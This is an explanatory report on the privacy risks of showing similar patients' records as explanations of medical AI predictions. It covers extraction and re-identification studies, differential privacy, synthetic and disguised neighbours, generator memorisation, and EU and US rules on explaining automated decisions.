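Random queries reveal few of the training records. Shokri and colleagues sent 1,000 random queries and displayed ten records for each. The 10,000 results were five times the number of hospital patients, but only about 3% of the patients appeared in them. For the photographs, it was below 2%. A few unusual records, especially mislabelled ones, were so influential that they appeared repeatedly. Realistic queries revealed much more of the data, but they also eventually stopped producing new records.

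The researchers then devised a method that reveals new records by choosing each query so that the records already seen have no influence on it.

| Training data | Records recovered | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1,790 of 1,800 | 99.4% |
| Income data | 91.5 of 2,000 (average) | 4.6% |
| Hospital data | 81.1 of 2,000 (average) | 4.0% |

The low figures for the income and hospital data do not mean those records are safe. Each record the method excludes uses up one dimension of the feature space, so it cannot recover more records than there are features. The photographs had 2,048 features, more than enough for 1,800 images, while the hospital data had 127.

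Another method avoids this limit by using each recovered record as the next query, but it can reach only records that appear in the explanations of others. In the hospital data, with five records shown, the largest group in which every record could eventually lead to every other contained 228 patients on average. About 727 of the 2,000 patients appeared in no other patient's explanation, so this method could not find them.

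Every record with a unique set of measurements is the nearest neighbour for at least one query, its own measurements, and usually for others close by. Finding those queries may be difficult for an outsider when there are many features and the outsider does not know what realistic patients look like, but it is not difficult for a doctor who enters real patients' measurements every day.

### What researchers have tested

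Very little research on explanations and privacy examines explanations that display real records. Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025), in *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 57 studies published from 2019 to 2024. Of the 21 studies in their table of deliberate attacks, only three involve explanations made of actual training records. Two are by Shokri's team. In the third, Goethals and colleagues studied counterfactual explanations that used real people from the training data who had a different outcome, and showed that these explanations could reveal private details about those people.

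The more recent comparison by Oksuz and colleagues, which covers work up to August 2026, shows the same imbalance. Of its 25 studies, eight use counterfactuals, six use raw gradients, and six use Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features. Thirteen are about copying the model, and only one of those is also about learning who was in the training data. The only study of influence, by Cohen and Giryes, measures a record's influence on its own prediction, and the attacker needs access to the model and its training. The comparison includes Shokri and colleagues' attacks on feature scores, but not their experiments with displayed records. None of the 25 studies tests a display of nearest neighbours.

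The gap may exist partly because displayed neighbours leave so little to infer. Much of the research looks for faint statistical traces. *DeepLeak* (2026), for example, attributes membership leaks to properties such as how strongly an explanation reacts to small changes in the input. Someone who can read A's record on a screen does not need such methods. Allana and colleagues also list influential examples under unintentional leaks, because the content of the explanation itself reveals the data. They add that developers and quality engineers may see sensitive details while investigating an error, as happens when a developer reads the neighbours of validation errors.

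Oksuz and colleagues urge researchers to distinguish between the person who asks for an explanation, the person whose data it contains and the attacker. In most of the attacks they compare, the explanation is about the case that someone submitted. An explanation that shows neighbours also contains data about people who did not request it. If a hospital gives a patient a printout that shows three similar patients, anyone who later finds the printout can read about all four. The same applies if the three similar patients come from a reference library that was not used in training.

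### Recognising patients from images without names

Hospitals usually remove names before they reuse medical images. The risk that someone could still identify a patient depends on who sees the images and what they can compare them with.

Human memory seems to be a minor danger. Fink, Römer and colleagues (2026), in *Radiologists' memory as a data protection risk*, had radiologists read ten chest X-rays, each labelled with an invented name. At least a day later, the radiologists saw newer X-rays of six of those patients, mixed with X-rays of six other people. The 33 radiologists in the main analysis said they remembered half of the repeat patients, but also 20% of the patients they had never seen. They correctly recalled a patient's invented name or position in the series in only 5 of 396 readings (1.3%). If a collection of 1,000 X-rays contained one patient whom a radiologist had seen before,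 a radiologist who felt they recognised a patient would be right only about once in 400 times. The study did not test whether radiologists recognise patients they have treated, or very unusual cases.

Software that compares images is far better at this. *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature* (Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues, 2022) trained a neural network to decide whether two chest X-rays came from the same person, using a public collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients. The network was right about 95.6% of the time when half of the pairs matched. When a version of the system searched for images similar to a given X-ray, the top result showed the same patient 99.6% of the time. Another version recognised 97% of matching pairs taken less than a year apart and 86% of those taken twelve years apart. New diseases made almost no difference,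 because the network relied mainly on anatomy such as the shape of the lungs and ribs.

Identifying a patient this way requires an X-ray already known to be theirs. Someone who has one, perhaps a clinic or an insurer, can use it to find the patient's other images and read the diagnosis or treatment history attached to them.

Other kinds of image carry the same risk. Heinrich (2026), in *Automatic Personal Identification Using a Single MRI Slice*, compared one slice from a head scan with 247,804 slices from 5,770 people. Using the best region, around the sinuses in the cheekbones, the method correctly identified 107 of 112 people. It needs no training, and in the one examination tested, it still found the right person after software had removed the face from the scan. *How much of a face is a face* found that black bars over the eyes in clinical photographs give limited protection against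 AI that reconstructs faces. Montenegro, Silva and Cardoso (2021), in *Towards Privacy-preserving Explanations in Medical Image Analysis*, studied this risk in explanations that show similar patients. Given unaltered iris photographs from a group of 115 patients, their network identified the right patient 90% of the time.

Embeddings can reveal information about patients even if a hospital keeps the images private. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues, 2026) tested five networks, none of which had been trained to identify people. The study compared the embedding of one brain scan with those of all the other scans in the dataset to find the most similar. With the riskiest network, the closest match came from the same patient up to 99% of the time in a dataset of 69 people, and more than 90% of the time in one of 150. A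 simple classifier also predicted patients' recorded sex from the embeddings, with an accuracy of 95.5% on the first dataset and 90.9% on the second. The datasets were small, every patient had at least one other scan to find, and the networks differed considerably in how much they revealed.

Bajar and colleagues found those matches with a nearest-neighbour search, the same method that neighbour explanations use to find examples. Someone who submits a scan of a known person to such a system may therefore get back an older scan of that person, with its diagnosis. The risk depends on the embedding. An embedding trained to group diseases may retain less about individual anatomy, and so may one that compares small patches of tissue, like the contextflow system for lung scans. Before using a system, a hospital can check for this by submitting new scans of patients already in the library and counting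 how often their earlier scans come up.

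## Attempts to protect privacy and what they cost the explanation

A hospital that shows patients' records as nearest training examples can protect those patients by limiting who sees the records, altering them or showing artificial ones instead. Each option makes the explanation less useful. Adding some randomness to the choice of real records cannot provide the standard mathematical guarantee of privacy, as a short proof shows, even if it affects the explanation less.

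### Real records and differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can change what a system releases. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes*, give the usual definition. Take any two datasets D and D′ that differ in a single record. A randomised system F satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every set S of possible outputs,

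P(F(D) is in S) ≤ exp(ε) × P(F(D′) is in S) + δ.

The guarantee is "pure" when δ is zero, and a smaller ε makes it stronger. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, a screen that has a 10% chance of appearing without patient A's record in the data has at most a 27% chance with it, so someone who sees that screen learns little about whether A is in the data. The relaxed version allows δ to be above zero, and Manna and Sett describe δ as the probability that the protection fails.

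Now suppose that a system displays only real training records, and that no other patient's record is identical to A's. Let D be the data with A's record, D′ the same data without it, and S all the screens that show it. Once the hospital deletes the record, the system cannot display it, so P(F(D′) is in S) = 0. The inequality becomes

P(F(D) is in S) ≤ exp(ε) × 0 + δ = δ.

Under the pure guarantee, the system can never show A's record, however large ε is. The same is true of every other record in the data. Under the relaxed guarantee, the system can show A's record with probability at most δ.

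An ordinary k-NN display always returns the same neighbours for the same query. A's record is certain to appear for the patient at (4, 4), so δ would have to be 1, which gives no privacy guarantee. Choosing the records at random can reduce δ, but not below k/n if the system always shows k of its n records. The records' chances of appearing add up to k, so at least one record has a chance of k/n or more. With three records shown from 2,000, δ is at least 0.0015 for a single query. To reach that minimum, the system would have to give every record an equal chance of appearing, so it would no longer select records for their similarity to the query.

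Training a model with differential privacy does not make a neighbour search private. The guarantee extends to anything computed from the model's output, as long as the computation does not use the training records again. Manna and Sett rely on this rule for explanations that score the parts of an X-ray. A neighbour search does use the records again, so the guarantee does not cover its results.

Patel, Shokri and Zick (2020), in *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy*, also designed their private explanations to score features, not to show examples. The noise causes problems even for feature scores. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) notes that a private explanation method has to be random, so it gives a different explanation each time someone asks about the same case. Allana and colleagues add that the noise can make explanations less faithful, especially for minority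 groups.

### Restricting who may look

Limiting access is the only option that leaves the neighbours unchanged. A doctor who already has permission to read the hospital's records can still use the display, but a patient who wants to challenge a prediction, or a reviewer from outside the hospital, gets no explanation.

Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought* describes a study in *Nature* in which Moritz Knolle and his co-workers attacked models trained on seven kinds of medical dataset. They found that the risk to individual patients could be far greater than the average risk, and that minority patients were over-represented among the most exposed 1%. Knolle recommends limiting access to the model or using differential privacy, which he says hospitals have not widely adopted. A hospital that displays real neighbours can protect them only by limiting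 access.

### Blurring, averaging and replacing identity

Montenegro and colleagues, whose network could identify patients from photographs of the iris, also tested three ways to disguise the photographs. Of their 1,795 images, 425 showed eyes with glaucoma. Using the original photographs, they trained one network to recognise the patient and another to detect glaucoma, then ran both on disguised photographs. A good disguise should prevent the first network from recognising the patient without affecting how well the second detects glaucoma.

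The first method blurs the photograph. The second averages photographs of K different patients with the same condition by overlaying them. The third replaces the patient's identity using a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. Here, the second network also checks that the new image looks like a chosen replacement patient and still has the original diagnosis.

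| Image | Original patient recognised | Replacement or contributing patient recognised | Glaucoma accuracy | Glaucoma F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.0% | | 93.2% | 87.8 |
| Slight blur | 69.4% | | 93.2% | 87.6 |
| Heavy blur | 19.4% | | 75.6% | 32.5 |
| Average of 3 patients | 7.1% | 22.9% | 82.4% | 61.5 |
| Average of 12 patients | 0.9% | 15.3% | 77.1% | 32.8 |
| Identity replaced, any patient | 0.5% | 74.7% | 79.2% | 62.2 |
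| Identity replaced, patient with same diagnosis | 1.8% | 78.4% | 86.6% | 76.0 |

The F1 score combines the share of glaucoma cases that the network finds with the share of its glaucoma diagnoses that are correct. It is more informative than accuracy here because 76% of the images show no glaucoma, so a program that always answered "no glaucoma" would be about 76% accurate without finding a single case. The accuracy of 77.1% for the average of 12 patients is little better than that, and the F1 score has fallen from 88 to 33.

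Blurring was the worst compromise between privacy and explanation. The heaviest blur largely removed the signs of glaucoma but still left almost a fifth of the patients recognisable.

Averaging is meant to provide K-anonymity, where each record is indistinguishable from at least K − 1 others. Someone trying to pick out one patient should then succeed at most one time in K, or about 8% of the time when K = 12. Montenegro and colleagues doubt that this is enough protection for such sensitive data.

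Averaging can also reveal an outcome that all the merged patients share, and a larger K does not fix this. Suppose the hospital merges patients A and B, who were both readmitted, into one displayed patient with a frailty of 5, a severity of 4.5 and the outcome "readmitted". Someone who knows that A is one of the two learns that A was readmitted. The averaging method for photographs has this problem because it deliberately groups patients with the same condition. For tables of data, Allana and colleagues cite a study of counterfactual explanations in which K-anonymity worked only where there were many similar records, so it would protect unusual patients least.

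Replacing the identity protected the original patient almost completely but exposed the replacement patient, whom the network recognised in about 75% of the images, not far below the 90% for undisguised photographs. The replacement patient also affected the apparent diagnosis. When that patient's glaucoma status differed from the original patient's, glaucoma accuracy fell to 65.1%, lower than always answering "no glaucoma" would achieve. Most patients in the collection had photographs of only one condition, which made it hard for the method to learn to distinguish features of the disease from features of the person.

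Montenegro and colleagues got their best compromise by combining the two methods. They used patients with the same diagnosis to make six identity-replaced versions of a photograph, then averaged them. The network then recognised the original patient in 2.6% of images and any of the contributing patients in 14.4%, with an F1 score of 79. But a network may still detect glaucoma from only some of its signs, and the researchers warn that the disguise may remove others that a doctor would need to see.

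### Separating the disease from the person

Montenegro and Cardoso (2023), in *Anonymizing Medical Case-Based Explanations Through Disentanglement*, tried to avoid borrowing anyone's identity. Their method works as follows:

1. A network converts each image into three lists of numbers, one for medical features, one for identity and one for everything else.
2. During training, the researchers swap one list with another patient's, generate a new image and convert that image into lists again. They penalise the network if the two lists they didn't swap have changed.
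3. A second network learns to invent identity lists that look realistic but do not match any training patient.
4. To disguise an image, the software replaces its identity list with an invented one and keeps the medical list.

On the iris photographs, a recognition network identified the original patient in only 0.6% of the disguised images. Its confidence in its best guess, whichever patient that was, was 11.8%, compared with about 65% for two earlier methods. Glaucoma accuracy was 90.3%, almost the same as for the original photographs, but the researchers do not report an F1 score for this test. A much simpler approach, averaging the identity lists of all the patients, did about as well. It reduced the network's confidence to 6.8% and kept glaucoma accuracy at 91.2%. Averaging evidently does much less damage when it does not change the medical features.

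On chest X-rays, the disguise reduced recognition of the original patient from 77.2% to 10.6%. The recognition network wrongly matched 14.0% of undisguised X-rays to a different patient, so 10.6% is no higher than expected for someone other than the original patient. Accuracy in detecting pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, fell from 81.7% to 78.4%.

Akhter, Dosi and colleagues (2026), in *Hide Identity, Preserve Pathology*, disguise chest X-rays with a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. They measure the chance that a network gives a true match a higher score than a false one, which would be 50% for guessing. The results were 47% for identification and 78% for diagnosis.

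When a k-NN system shows a disguised photograph of a neighbour, the neighbour is still a real patient whose label counted towards the prediction. But the reader can no longer check how closely that patient resembles the new one, because part of the photograph is invented.

### Neighbours who never existed

A synthetic neighbour has no such link to the prediction. Campos, Petrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Diffusion Models for Privacy-preserving Medical Case-based Explanations*, built a library of artificial chest X-rays to explain diagnoses of an enlarged heart:

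1. They trained a diffusion model on real X-rays and generated 1,000 synthetic ones, half with an enlarged heart and half without.
2. For each synthetic image, one network found the most similar training image.
3. Another network estimated the probability that the two images showed the same patient. If it was above 50%, the researchers removed the synthetic image.
4. To explain a diagnosis, the software retrieves the most similar of the remaining images, using the last layer of features from the network that makes the diagnosis.

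The third step removed 161 images. A radiologist then judged whether each image in a sample showed an enlarged heart, and agreed with the intended label for 70.7% of the synthetic images and with the recorded label for 76.0% of the real ones. The radiologist disagreed with the label for 20% of each kind, and found the remaining 9.3% of the synthetic images and 4.0% of the real ones too unclear to judge. The experiment's design implies that the radiologist agreed with the label for 53 of 75 synthetic images and 19 of 25 real ones, and these samples are far too small to show that the two kinds of image are equally clear.

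The filter is also imperfect. In tests on real X-rays, the first network's top result was from the right patient 94.3% of the time, and the second network recognised 91.1% of matching pairs. If both rates held for synthetic copies and the errors were independent, about one copy in seven would get through. An exact copy should be easier to catch than a second X-ray of the same person, so fewer may get through. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that their method's privacy is unproven.

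The proof about real records does not apply to synthetic neighbours. An artificial patient can appear whether or not A's record is in the data, so the probability that was zero in the proof need not be zero here. A generator trained with differential privacy could therefore supply neighbours with a formal privacy guarantee. Campos and colleagues rejected this option because, they wrote, such methods struggled with images larger than 32 by 32 pixels, and a doctor cannot interpret images that small.

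The larger problem is that artificial neighbours do not mean what real ones do. Suppose that the hospital displays an artificial patient with a frailty of 4.5, a severity of 4.5 and the outcome "readmitted". The model never trained on this patient, so the patient cannot have influenced the prediction. The generator also produced the outcome, so two readmissions among three such neighbours do not mean that two of three similar patients were readmitted. A developer looking for labelling errors has no original record to check.

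The hospital could make synthetic cases the real reason for a prediction by training the model on them, but this may reduce accuracy. Campos and colleagues found that a classifier trained on their 1,000 synthetic images was 69.0% accurate, compared with 87.3% for one trained on 96,161 real images, although much of that gap may come from the difference in the number of images.

### Neighbours from other hospitals

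Federated learning lets several hospitals train a shared model without pooling their records. Each hospital trains a copy on its own data and sends the updated parameters to a central server, which averages them. A doctor at one hospital uses a model trained partly on other hospitals' records but cannot look at those records.

In *Towards Case-based Interpretability for Medical Federated Learning*, Latorre, Petrychenko and colleagues (2024) used synthetic neighbours to fill this gap. They treated three public collections of chest X-rays as three hospitals and trained a shared model with differential privacy to detect pleural effusion. They also trained a separate image generator at each hospital. For each new patient, the doctor sees the three most similar synthetic images from each hospital.

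The private federated model had an F1 score of 0.72 on new images from the same three collections, compared with 0.86 for an ordinary model trained on the pooled data. On a fourth collection, the scores were 0.78 and 0.86. The experiment does not show how much of the difference came from the privacy noise and how much from training at separate sites.

A radiologist assessed the neighbours for five patients without realising that the images were artificial. The radiologist's ranking of the images by similarity also agreed better with the model's ranking than with one based on a standard measure of image similarity. This shows that the idea can work, but five patients are too few to estimate how often it does.

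The privacy guarantee covers the model that makes the diagnosis, but the images on the screen come from generators trained on patients' X-rays without privacy protection. If a generator copies a patient's X-ray, the system will send it to doctors at other hospitals, which federated learning was supposed to prevent. Latorre and colleagues leave this problem to future research.

### Generators that copy their patients

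In *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens. They trained diffusion models on four medical datasets and generated as many synthetic images as there were training images. Where the table gives two figures, each is for a different diffusion model.

| Training data | Number of training images | Training images copied | Synthetic images that were copies |
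|---|---|---|---|
| CT scans of heart arteries | 242 | 44%, 41% | 92%, 83% |
| MRI scans of knees | 904 | 40%, 48% | 76%, 87% |
| MRI scans of brains | 1,000 | 25%, 31% | 37%, 51% |
| Chest X-rays | 10,000 | 33% | 55% |

On average, the models copied 37.2% of the training images, and 68.7% of the synthetic images were copies. The second figure is higher because a model can copy the same patient several times.

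These figures depend on what counts as a copy. Dar and colleagues compared each training image with its closest match among real images kept out of training, and set the threshold so that only 5% of these matches exceeded it. About 5% of training images would seem to have a "copy" among real images the model had never seen. The heart and knee datasets also had about four times as many synthetic images as held-out ones, which gave the synthetic images more chances to produce a close match. This imbalance cannot explain the results for brains and chest X-rays, where the numbers of synthetic and held-out images were equal and the models still copied 25% to 33% of the training images.

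Aydin, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *RELICT-NI*, found a similarly high rate when experts judged the images. They trained a diffusion model on 774 CT scans of patients with bleeding in the brain. Two experts compared 50 synthetic scans with the most similar training scans and judged 45 (90%) to be replicas. Of 50 synthetic MRI scans of blood vessels from a GAN trained on 1,782 scans, the experts judged only five to be replicas.

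The CT model was large, its dataset was small, and the dataset contained two scans of each patient taken within a day of each other. All three can encourage copying. The MRI result may also be too low, because the experts saw only the training scan that one similarity measure ranked closest to each image, and other measures picked a different scan for all 50 images.

Dar and colleagues found that larger datasets, smaller models and random alterations to the training images reduced copying, while training for too long increased it. A GAN trained on the chest X-rays appeared to make no copies, as the few images flagged seemed to be false alarms. Its images were only slightly worse than the diffusion model's. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) cites another comparison in which diffusion models copied brain scans and chest X-rays more than a GAN did, particularly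 when the dataset was small.

Removing names can reduce privacy. *The Devil is in the Prompts* (2025) links chest X-ray generators' copying of training data to the traces that de-identification leaves in the training captions.

Two studies found no copies of real medical images among synthetic ones. *CRAFT* (2026) compared synthetic images with the training images by structural similarity, a score that is 1 for identical images. No pair scored above 0.95, even with a training set of only 454 images. *Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-aware Synthetic Chest CT via Class-Conditional Latent Sampling* (2026) matched each synthetic slice of a chest scan with the most similar real one. Even the closest pairs had visibly different blood vessels and lung shapes.

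A high threshold for structural similarity is weak evidence by itself, because the score compares images position by position and a slightly shifted copy can score poorly. *CRAFT* includes a better test, which measures each synthetic image's distance from the nearest training image and from the nearest real image not used in training. On the two datasets where the synthetic images were especially close to real ones, they were about as close to the unused images as to the training images. Widespread copying would have brought them closer to the training images, although the test might miss a few copies.

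### Catching the copies

A hospital can search for copies of training scans before it uses a library of synthetic ones. Aydin and colleagues divide the distance between a synthetic scan and its closest training scan by the average distance to the 50 closest. A very low ratio means that the synthetic scan is unusually close to one patient's scan and may be a copy. For the CT scans, a threshold of 0.25 matched the experts' judgments on all of the first 50 images and flagged 905 of another 1,000. For the MRI scans, no threshold on any measure separated the copies from the other images.

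In *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models*, Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate structural similarity even when a copy is shifted or has different brightness. On brain scans, the network's F1 score for classifying copies was on average 33 percentage points higher than those of existing methods when the images were aligned, and 46 points higher when they were not. The network is also several orders of magnitude faster than calculating structural similarity directly, so a hospital could use it to check a large library.

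Uschmann, Spreckelsen and Festag (2026), in *Ensuring data protection for eye images by combining fine-tuned image synthesis*, argue that a synthetic eye that closely resembles a real person may expose that person, unless it resembles many other people equally and so singles no one out. They therefore reject a fixed limit on similarity and release an image only if at least 60 real photographs are almost as close to it as the closest one. For example, if the closest photograph is at a distance of 0.100, 60 photographs must be within 0.117.

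The test flagged more than 97% of real photographs that the researchers had rotated, flipped or cropped, which shows that it can detect altered copies. It also rejected 1,348 of 2,000 synthetic images. The images that passed were less realistic as a group, scoring 82.6 on a standard measure of distance from real images, compared with 51.3 for those that failed. Part of this difference is unavoidable because copies of real photographs look realistic. Uschmann and colleagues state that their method offers no formal guarantee like that of differential privacy.

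Aydin and colleagues suggest adding such a filter to a generator trained with differential privacy, which could catch copies that the noise failed to prevent. But the filter uses the real records again, so the generator's formal privacy guarantee would not automatically cover the filtered library. The filter might keep or remove a particular image depending on whether A's record is in the data.

Filters are likely to disadvantage patients with rare conditions the most. Scardace and colleagues cite evidence that generators are more likely to copy cases from under-represented groups, and Dombrowski and Kainz (2026) warn in *Can Diffusion Models Generalize?* that generators often fail to learn features such as rare diseases well. A good synthetic example of a rare disease may therefore be a copy, which a filter should remove. Uschmann and colleagues propose a rule under which even an original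 image would fail if too few real patients resembled it. The remaining library would consist mostly of typical cases, but doctors may benefit most from seeing similar patients when a disease is rare.

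## Neighbours as grounds for checking and contesting a decision

Disguised or artificial neighbours make it difficult for someone to check a decision they dispute. A useful check requires the real records, so whether it is possible depends largely on what the hospital keeps and who may see it. Courts and regulators have begun to set rules for explaining software's decisions, though they did not write them with nearest training examples in mind.

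### What an auditor could do with a stored record

Suppose that the hospital stores a record of every prediction its k-NN system makes. For the new patient at (4, 4), an auditor could use each item in the record for a different check:

| Item in the record | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|
| The patient's own scores | Whether the system used correct information about the patient |
| Version of the training data | Whether the system left out a closer patient, or that patient joined the data later |
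| Distance rule and value of k | Whether A, B and C really were the three nearest |
| Neighbours and their labels | Whether the labels match the hospital's files and produce the reported vote |

The distance rule is easy to overlook. If the hospital has since started recording severity out of fifty, the current software returns B, D and A as the nearest neighbours for the same patient. Without the old distance rule, the auditor could not tell whether the stored record was false or the scale had changed.

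Stored records also help after someone finds a mistake. If A in fact stayed well at home, the auditor can look up every prediction in which A voted and rerun those votes with the correct label. A wrong measurement is harder to trace than a wrong label, because it may also have kept A out of votes where A belonged. Rerunning the votes would not undo any effect A had on a learned embedding.

These checks test the prediction only if the neighbours produced it. With post hoc retrieval, the auditor would need the model as well.

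Even for k-NN, the record does not show why the neighbours have the labels they have. B may have come back because the first treatment failed, or because B had nobody at home to help. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) list incorrect labels, especially subjective ones, and biased samples among the reasons models discriminate. An auditor could recompute every vote correctly and notice neither problem. The record also does not show why the hospital chose frailty and severity as its features.

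### A refused phone contract

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. Her dispute led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025).

CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people significantly affected by a fully automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet had told CK her score and explained that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had arrived at the score. The information also showed her to have very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with what had happened.

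The Court of Justice of the European Union held that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. It must let the person understand which of their data the system used. The Court added that the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why the assessment that counted against CK differed from the one it had shown her.

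The Court did not discuss neighbour explanations, so how it would treat them can only be inferred. The words "actually applied" count against post hoc retrieval, because the retrieved cases are not part of the procedure that produced the decision, whereas a k-NN system's neighbours are. But a list of three other people does not show someone which of their own data the system used, so even for a k-NN system, the explanation would have to name the features compared.

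The hospital could give the explanation the Court suggested without citing neighbours, by telling the new patient that, with a frailty of 6 and a severity of 2, the prediction would have been no readmission. This describes the k-NN system accurately and reveals nobody else's record. It would also be easier to act on than the records of A, B and C.

### Other people's scores as a check

A company could still give a clear explanation that was false. The Vienna court enforcing the 2019 ruling worried about this and appointed an expert to work out what Dun & Bradstreet should disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the formula, the value the company had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value.

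To let CK verify this information, the expert also wanted the company to supply a list of scores from the six months before and the six months after hers, all calculated by the same rule. It is unclear from the judgment's description of the list whose scores it would contain. But the Vienna court then asked what should happen if CK could check the information only by seeing data about third parties who had gone through the same profiling. Together, these passages show that the expert and the court had other people's scores in mind as a check on accuracy.

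Such a list could expose a false explanation. If it included someone with the same relevant data as CK but a much higher score, then either the company had not applied the same rule to both people or the rule used something the company had not disclosed. The proposal raised a privacy problem because CK would need to see that person's data as well as the score to make the comparison.

Unlike a display of nearest training examples, the list would show what the company had concluded about other people, so it could help answer Doshi-Velez and colleagues' question of why similar cases got different decisions. To support this kind of challenge, a hospital would need a reference library of its earlier predictions and what it did in response to them, in addition to its training data.

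The Court of Justice of the European Union left open whether the company had to show CK other people's scores. If a company believes the information it owes someone contains protected data about third parties, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see, which can be no more than their rights require. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access where it would compromise a trade secret, because the interests must be weighed case by case.

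For neighbour-based explanations, this suggests that a company cannot refuse all explanation on the ground that its system relies on other people's records, nor assume that it may show those records to anyone who asks. In a dispute about the readmission prediction, the hospital could give the records of A, B and C to the court, which could have an expert recompute the distances and the vote. The patient would then learn whether the explanation was true without seeing the other patients' records.

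The patient's direct access to the records might depend on how the software used them. If the three labels decided the result, the patient has a strong argument that seeing the records is necessary to challenge it. That argument is weaker if the software only retrieved the records afterwards, because they are then poor evidence of how the decision was made. No court has to accept this distinction, but it follows from a test of necessity.

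The Vienna court had also asked whether the company should disguise the other people's identities. The ruling does not settle this, although it requires companies to disclose information in ways that respect other people's rights wherever possible. CK could still check the arithmetic if names were removed, but not if the measurements were changed.

### The EU's newer right to an explanation

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so it may not help a patient whose doctor considers a prediction and then decides. Article 86 of the EU AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, is broader in this respect. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk AI system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. An affected person who believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can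 demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

Article 86 is narrower in another respect, because it covers only the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, except for one category. The list includes uses in employment and education, and the leasing industry body Leaseurope notes that systems for judging people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. The article doesn't cover software that is high-risk only because it is a regulated product, as diagnostic software often is.

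The dates are awkward. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act shortly before most of it was due to apply. According to the law firm COBALT, the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026. The resulting timetable is as follows:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general, including Article 86 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules that classify and regulate the high-risk uses in Annex III |
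| 2 August 2028 | The same rules for high-risk products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

The EU AI Act's amended *Entry into Force and Application* does not list Article 86, which gives the right to an explanation, among the delayed provisions. As of December 2026, that right therefore formally applies, but the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk do not. A claimant could argue that Annex III already lists the relevant uses, while a company could reply that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027.

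Under another amended provision, which also favours the company, the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the classification rules take effect only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption does not cover systems intended for public authorities. On a literal reading, a private lender could keep using an older credit-scoring system without ever owing its customers an explanation under Article 86, though they might still be owed one under the GDPR. This is an interpretation, not a ruling.

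*The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, reports that in May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems. The final version is due by August 2027.

Neighbours alone would probably not satisfy Article 86 even when it clearly applies. Suppose a loan officer rejects an application after a k-NN system finds three similar borrowers, two of whom defaulted. The three records show how the system reached its output, but not whether the officer could overrule it, whether she considered anything else, or which facts about the applicant counted most. The lender would have to explain all of this separately, and could do so without telling the applicant about two other people's defaults.

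### Software that a clinician can review

In the United States, the nearest equivalent for clinical software is a test for deciding which products to regulate, and it gives patients no right to an explanation. The 21st Century Cures Act of 13 December 2016 excludes some software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them. Software that does not meet all four criteria can still reach hospitals, but the FDA can regulate it as a device.

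The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the current interpretation. This guidance, dated 29 January 2026, replaced a version issued earlier that month. It is not binding, and developers may comply with the law in other ways.

Most of the retrieval systems that researchers have tested with doctors would fail a criterion before the fourth. Software that analyses medical images fails the first, so a search for similar lung scans or skin lesions would still be a device however clearly it displayed its results. Software for patients rather than clinicians is also a device.

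A system that uses a patient's frailty and severity scores has a better chance of avoiding the FDA's device rules. According to examples in its guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce those rules for software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from ordinary measurements and smoking history. It does intend to enforce them for software that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours, and for software that uses daily readings to predict whether a patient with heart failure will need to go to hospital. It is unclear how the FDA would treat software that predicts readmission within a month.

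If the system met the other criteria, neighbours could supply part of what the FDA recommends for the fourth. This comparison is analysis, since the guidance does not assess neighbour explanations as such:

| What the FDA recommends | What a neighbour display provides |
|---|---|
| The software's purpose, intended users and intended patients | Nothing |
| The inputs it needs, how to obtain them and why they matter | Some of the inputs, if the display includes the features |
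| A plain description of the method, the data and the results of validation studies | A few records from the data |
| Information about this patient, including missing or unexpected values | Similar patients and, if displayed, how close they are |

The guidance lists "comparison to a reference/normal database" as one way to make clear how the software's logic applied to a patient. In one acceptable example, software suggests follow-up options for someone with chronic lung disease based on age and daily step count, and displays the patient's averages beside those of people in its database with a similar age, disease severity and background.

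Close matches matter in two other examples. Software that ranks cancer drugs passes the fourth criterion partly because it identifies the clinical studies that best match the patient, while software that ranks treatments for depression fails partly because it does not identify such studies. The matches are studies rather than patients, but the reasoning is similar because a clinician can judge a recommendation better after seeing how well the evidence fits the case.

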